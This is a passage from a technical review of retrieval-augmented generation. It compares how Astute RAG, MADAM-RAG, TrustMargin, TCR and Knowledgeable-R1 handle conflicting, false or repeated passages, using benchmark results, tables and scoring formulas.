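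Filtering explains much of Astute RAG's gain over ordinary retrieval. Gemini's accuracy was 53.7% with ordinary retrieval, 57.9% when it only removed irrelevant generated and retrieved passages without grouping the rest, and 59.2% with Astute RAG.

### Source labels and repetition

Astute RAG's source labels had little effect. Without them, Gemini's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.6%, or about six questions, but it rose slightly on TriviaQA.

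*Whose Facts Win?* tested how source labels affect which information 13 language models prefer. It used facts about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on memory. Each input contained two tables, each with a named source, that gave different values for the same fact. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users.

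Repetition could reverse this order. Models favored a table from one social media user over the government's when the user's table appeared twice, although no new source supported it. When two users agreed but their names were listed above a single table, most models still preferred the government source. A developer can therefore reduce the effect of repetition by merging passages that agree, as Astute RAG's grouping step does, and listing their sources together.

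Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. Training worked better for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The researchers trained it to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. No label marked a passage as the model's own memory, so the experiment didn't measure how much such a label would reduce trust in the passage.

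### When every retrieved passage is bad

Wang, Wan and colleagues also tested Claude on RGB, a benchmark for noisy retrieval, giving it only retrieved passages that did not help answer the question. Claude scored more than 50 points lower with ordinary RAG than with no passages. With Astute RAG, it came close to its score without passages, but with the other RAG methods it stayed far below.

A passage that lacks the answer is easier to reject than one that supports a false answer. The 2025 paper *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* tested Qwen2.5-7B on the harder case, using three sets of questions with false passages. Averaged over the sets, the model answered 28.0% of questions correctly without passages, 10.9% with ordinary RAG and 10.1% with Astute RAG.

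Astute RAG therefore gave this model no protection. The model's size probably explains part of the difference from Claude, since the method requires the model to follow long instructions and judge which group is most reliable. A small model also recalls fewer facts that could contradict a false passage.

### Questions with several right answers

Astute RAG selects one answer, but some conflicts arise because a question has more than one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests this with RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 questions about names that several people or things share. For example, a system asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist.

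Each question has one to three right answers and an average of 5.53 documents. The number of documents supporting each right answer varies and may be as low as one. The researchers also added up to two irrelevant documents and up to two false ones, in which they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it gives every right answer and none of the wrong ones.

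The paper that introduced MADAM-RAG compares it with Astute RAG and with a single prompt containing all the documents. In MADAM-RAG, separate copies of a model each answer from one document. Another call to the model summarises their answers, and each copy can then revise its own answer, for up to three rounds. The paper's table also includes a part of FaithEval in which the documents conflict but only one answer is right.

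| Model | FaithEval, single prompt | FaithEval, Astute RAG | RAMDocs, single prompt | RAMDocs, Astute RAG | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 37.1 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 | 44.6 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG clearly beat the single prompt on FaithEval but not on RAMDocs, where its score with GPT-4o-mini was about half the single prompt's. This is probably because choosing the best-supported group discards right answers along with false ones, so the low RAMDocs scores are weak evidence that Astute RAG fails to detect false passages.

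A separate test, however, used 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents that promoted a false answer. Scores for both Astute RAG and the single prompt fell by 46% as false documents were added. MADAM-RAG did better than either, but its score also fell.

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of vitamin D guidelines that recommended 400 international units in 2010 and 600 to 800 in 2020. Both documents may report their guidelines correctly, but a user probably needs the newer one. The paper's system classifies conflicts as ones of fact, time or opinion before it resolves them. A small classifier checks for conflicts first, and a language model reviews only some cases. This two-stage check detected conflicts with 90.8% accuracy and reduced costs by 62%.

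### Which generated passages help

COMBO and Astute RAG accept whatever style the generator produces. In *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead varied the tone (authoritative or conversational), detail (fine or broad) and form (structured or unstructured) of the generated passages. The combinations give eight types, from research papers (authoritative, detailed and structured) to social media posts (conversational, broad and unstructured).

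Qwen2.5-32B wrote the passages and answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA call for short answers, FEVER for a judgment of whether a claim is true, and ELI5 for long explanations. Form had the largest effect, with unstructured types averaging 51.4 across the four datasets and structured ones 49.8. Tone and detail made almost no difference on average.

Tone did matter for some tasks. Authoritative passages did slightly better than conversational ones on FEVER, averaging 84.3 against 83.0. Conversational passages did better on ELI5 (25.2 against 22.3), but retrieved Wikipedia passages beat all eight generated types on that task.

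The researchers then combined generated passages with Wikipedia text in two ways. A direct mix puts both in the input unchanged. In a style-transformation mix, a language model first rewrites the Wikipedia text in the style of the generated passages. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the three best types. Wikipedia alone averaged 45.6.

| Type of generated passage | Generated only | Direct mix | Style-transformation mix |
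|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative, detailed, unstructured | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Conversational, detailed, unstructured | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.7 |
| Conversational, broad, unstructured | 51.4 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

Rewriting the retrieved text gave the best average for every type. This is consistent with the QREAM experiments, in which rewritten passages competed better with generated ones. The gains over a direct mix were only 0.3 to 2.0 points, and with 500 questions per dataset, the smaller gains may be due to chance.

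Li, Hu and colleagues evaluated the answers but did not check whether the passages were true. An authoritative style may help a reader find the answer, but it may also make a made-up claim more convincing. Rewriting retrieved text, as with QREAM, can also introduce errors.

### Choosing between finished answers

*Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups methods by when they combine sources. Some put everything in the context, which may overload the model. Others combine the sources while the model writes each word, which can make the text less coherent. A third group compares finished answers, which loses detail.

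*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares finished answers. The model answers once from memory (D) and once from retrieved passages (R). The software then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer y under three prompts: the question alone (ℓ_Q), the question with the passages (ℓ_QP), and the passages alone (ℓ_P).

The calculation has two parts:

prior = ℓ_Q(R) − ℓ_Q(D)

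binding = [ℓ_QP(R) − ℓ_P(R)] − [ℓ_QP(D) − ℓ_P(D)]

The prior is strongly negative if the model's memory favours its own answer. Binding measures how much the question increases the support that the passages give to R, compared with D. Subtracting ℓ_P keeps a name from scoring well merely because it appears often in the passages. The system chooses R if

prior + 0.5 × binding > −1.5

In a made-up version of the *Strain* example, D is "Breckenridge" and R is "Mitra":

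| Answer | Question alone | Question and passages | Passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Breckenridge | −1.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 |

The prior is −3.0 − (−1.0) = −2.0, and binding is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The total is −2.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, which is above the threshold, so the system chooses Mitra. But a confident hallucination can override good evidence. If the model had been more certain about Breckenridge, with a prior of −3.0, the total would be −2.25 and the system would keep the false name.

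With Llama 3.1 8B, this rule gave an average F1 score of 42.6 on two sets of complex questions, compared with 37.3 when the model answered from memory and 36.3 when it used retrieved passages. The rule needs no training or further text generation, but it does need the model's probabilities, and it can't help when both answers are wrong. The researchers did not test it with an answer taken from a generated passage.

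### Training a reader on conflicts

A reader can also learn from examples when to trust a passage. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate a passage's topic from its truth. This is difficult for ordinary text encoders because sentences such as "Mitra plays Charlotte" and "Breckenridge plays Charlotte" are similar in meaning but contradict each other. The paper therefore trains one encoder to place such pairs close together and another to place them far apart.

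TCR gives the model that reads the passage three numbers: the passage's relevance, its factual consistency, and an estimate of whether the model can answer from memory. Training adjusts a small set of added inputs so that the model can use these numbers. On a measure of how often misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge, TCR scored 29.3 points lower than prompting alone.

It also beat Astute RAG by 3.6 points on Natural Questions, but that test used only the top result from Google, so Astute RAG had little to group. The consistency score may also miss errors, because it compares the passage with the question, and a passage that names the wrong actor doesn't contradict a question such as "Who plays Charlotte?"

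Knowledgeable-R1, the reinforcement learning method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, has the model answer each training question with and without a passage. It also calculates how probable the answer given without the passage is when the passage is in the input. If that answer was right and the passage is misleading, training makes the model more likely to keep it.

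Retrieved passages are usually helpful, so ordinary training would soon teach the model to ignore its memory. To prevent this, the method reduces the penalty when an answer from memory does worse than the group average. With A as the difference from that average, adjusted for how much the rewards vary, the training signal for a memory answer is

A if A > 0, and βA otherwise

where β is between 0.01 and 1 and changes during training.

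On the false passages that Astute RAG had failed on, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 36.9% after this training, compared with 24.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieved passages. With correct passages, it averaged 77.2%, slightly below the 78.3% from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its average with false passages was also higher than the 28.0% it had scored before training with no passages, so some of the gain must come from learning to answer these kinds of question, not only from learning to resist false passages.

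Half of the training passages for these questions were false, but the method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on false passages when only 1% of the training passages were false. Like most of the newer methods, it has results only for small open models, so whether it helps the strongest current reader models is unknown.

### When agreement is misleading

Agreement between a generated and a retrieved passage is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. Let g be the probability that the generated answer is right, r the same probability for the retrieved answer, and c the chance that two wrong answers are identical. If the sources make errors independently,

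P(right | they agree) = g·r / [g·r + (1 − g)(1 − r)·c]

Suppose the generated passage gives the right answer 50% of the time (g = 0.5) and the retrieved passage 70% of the time (r = 0.7). If two wrong answers match only 5% of the time (c = 0.05), an answer that both passages give is right about 98% of the time. If wrong answers match 80% of the time (c = 0.8) because most repeat the same common mistake, that falls to about 74%. It would be lower still if both sources tended to fail on the same questions.

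Generated and retrieved passages are likely to share mistakes because generators learn from much of the same text that retrievers search. If many web pages repeat a false story about a historical figure, the generator may repeat it too, and the retriever may return one of those pages. COMBO would give the two passages a high compatibility score. Astute RAG would put them in one group, and more retrieved copies would make that group look stronger.

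A language model may also have written the retrieved page, as with the published report containing the claim that John P. Hale attended law school at the University of Pennsylvania. If the page comes from the same model's earlier output, its agreement with the generated passage adds no evidence, and the probability that the answer is right stays at g. A developer can avoid this by searching a collection that predates language models, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many of these experiments, but that collection will lack newer facts.

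For an obscure subject, the retriever may find nothing relevant. COMBO's scores are then all zero, so it pairs passages at random, as Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge. Astute RAG may be left with a single group containing only the generated passage. Relying on memory worked well on RGB because Claude knew many of the answers, but a model is most likely to invent facts about subjects with few pages to retrieve.

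With the source labels, a developer can have the system report when only the model's memory supports an answer, or withhold the answer until a retrieved passage supports it. Withholding would prevent some false answers, but it would also lose the correct answers that Astute RAG recovered from memory on RGB.
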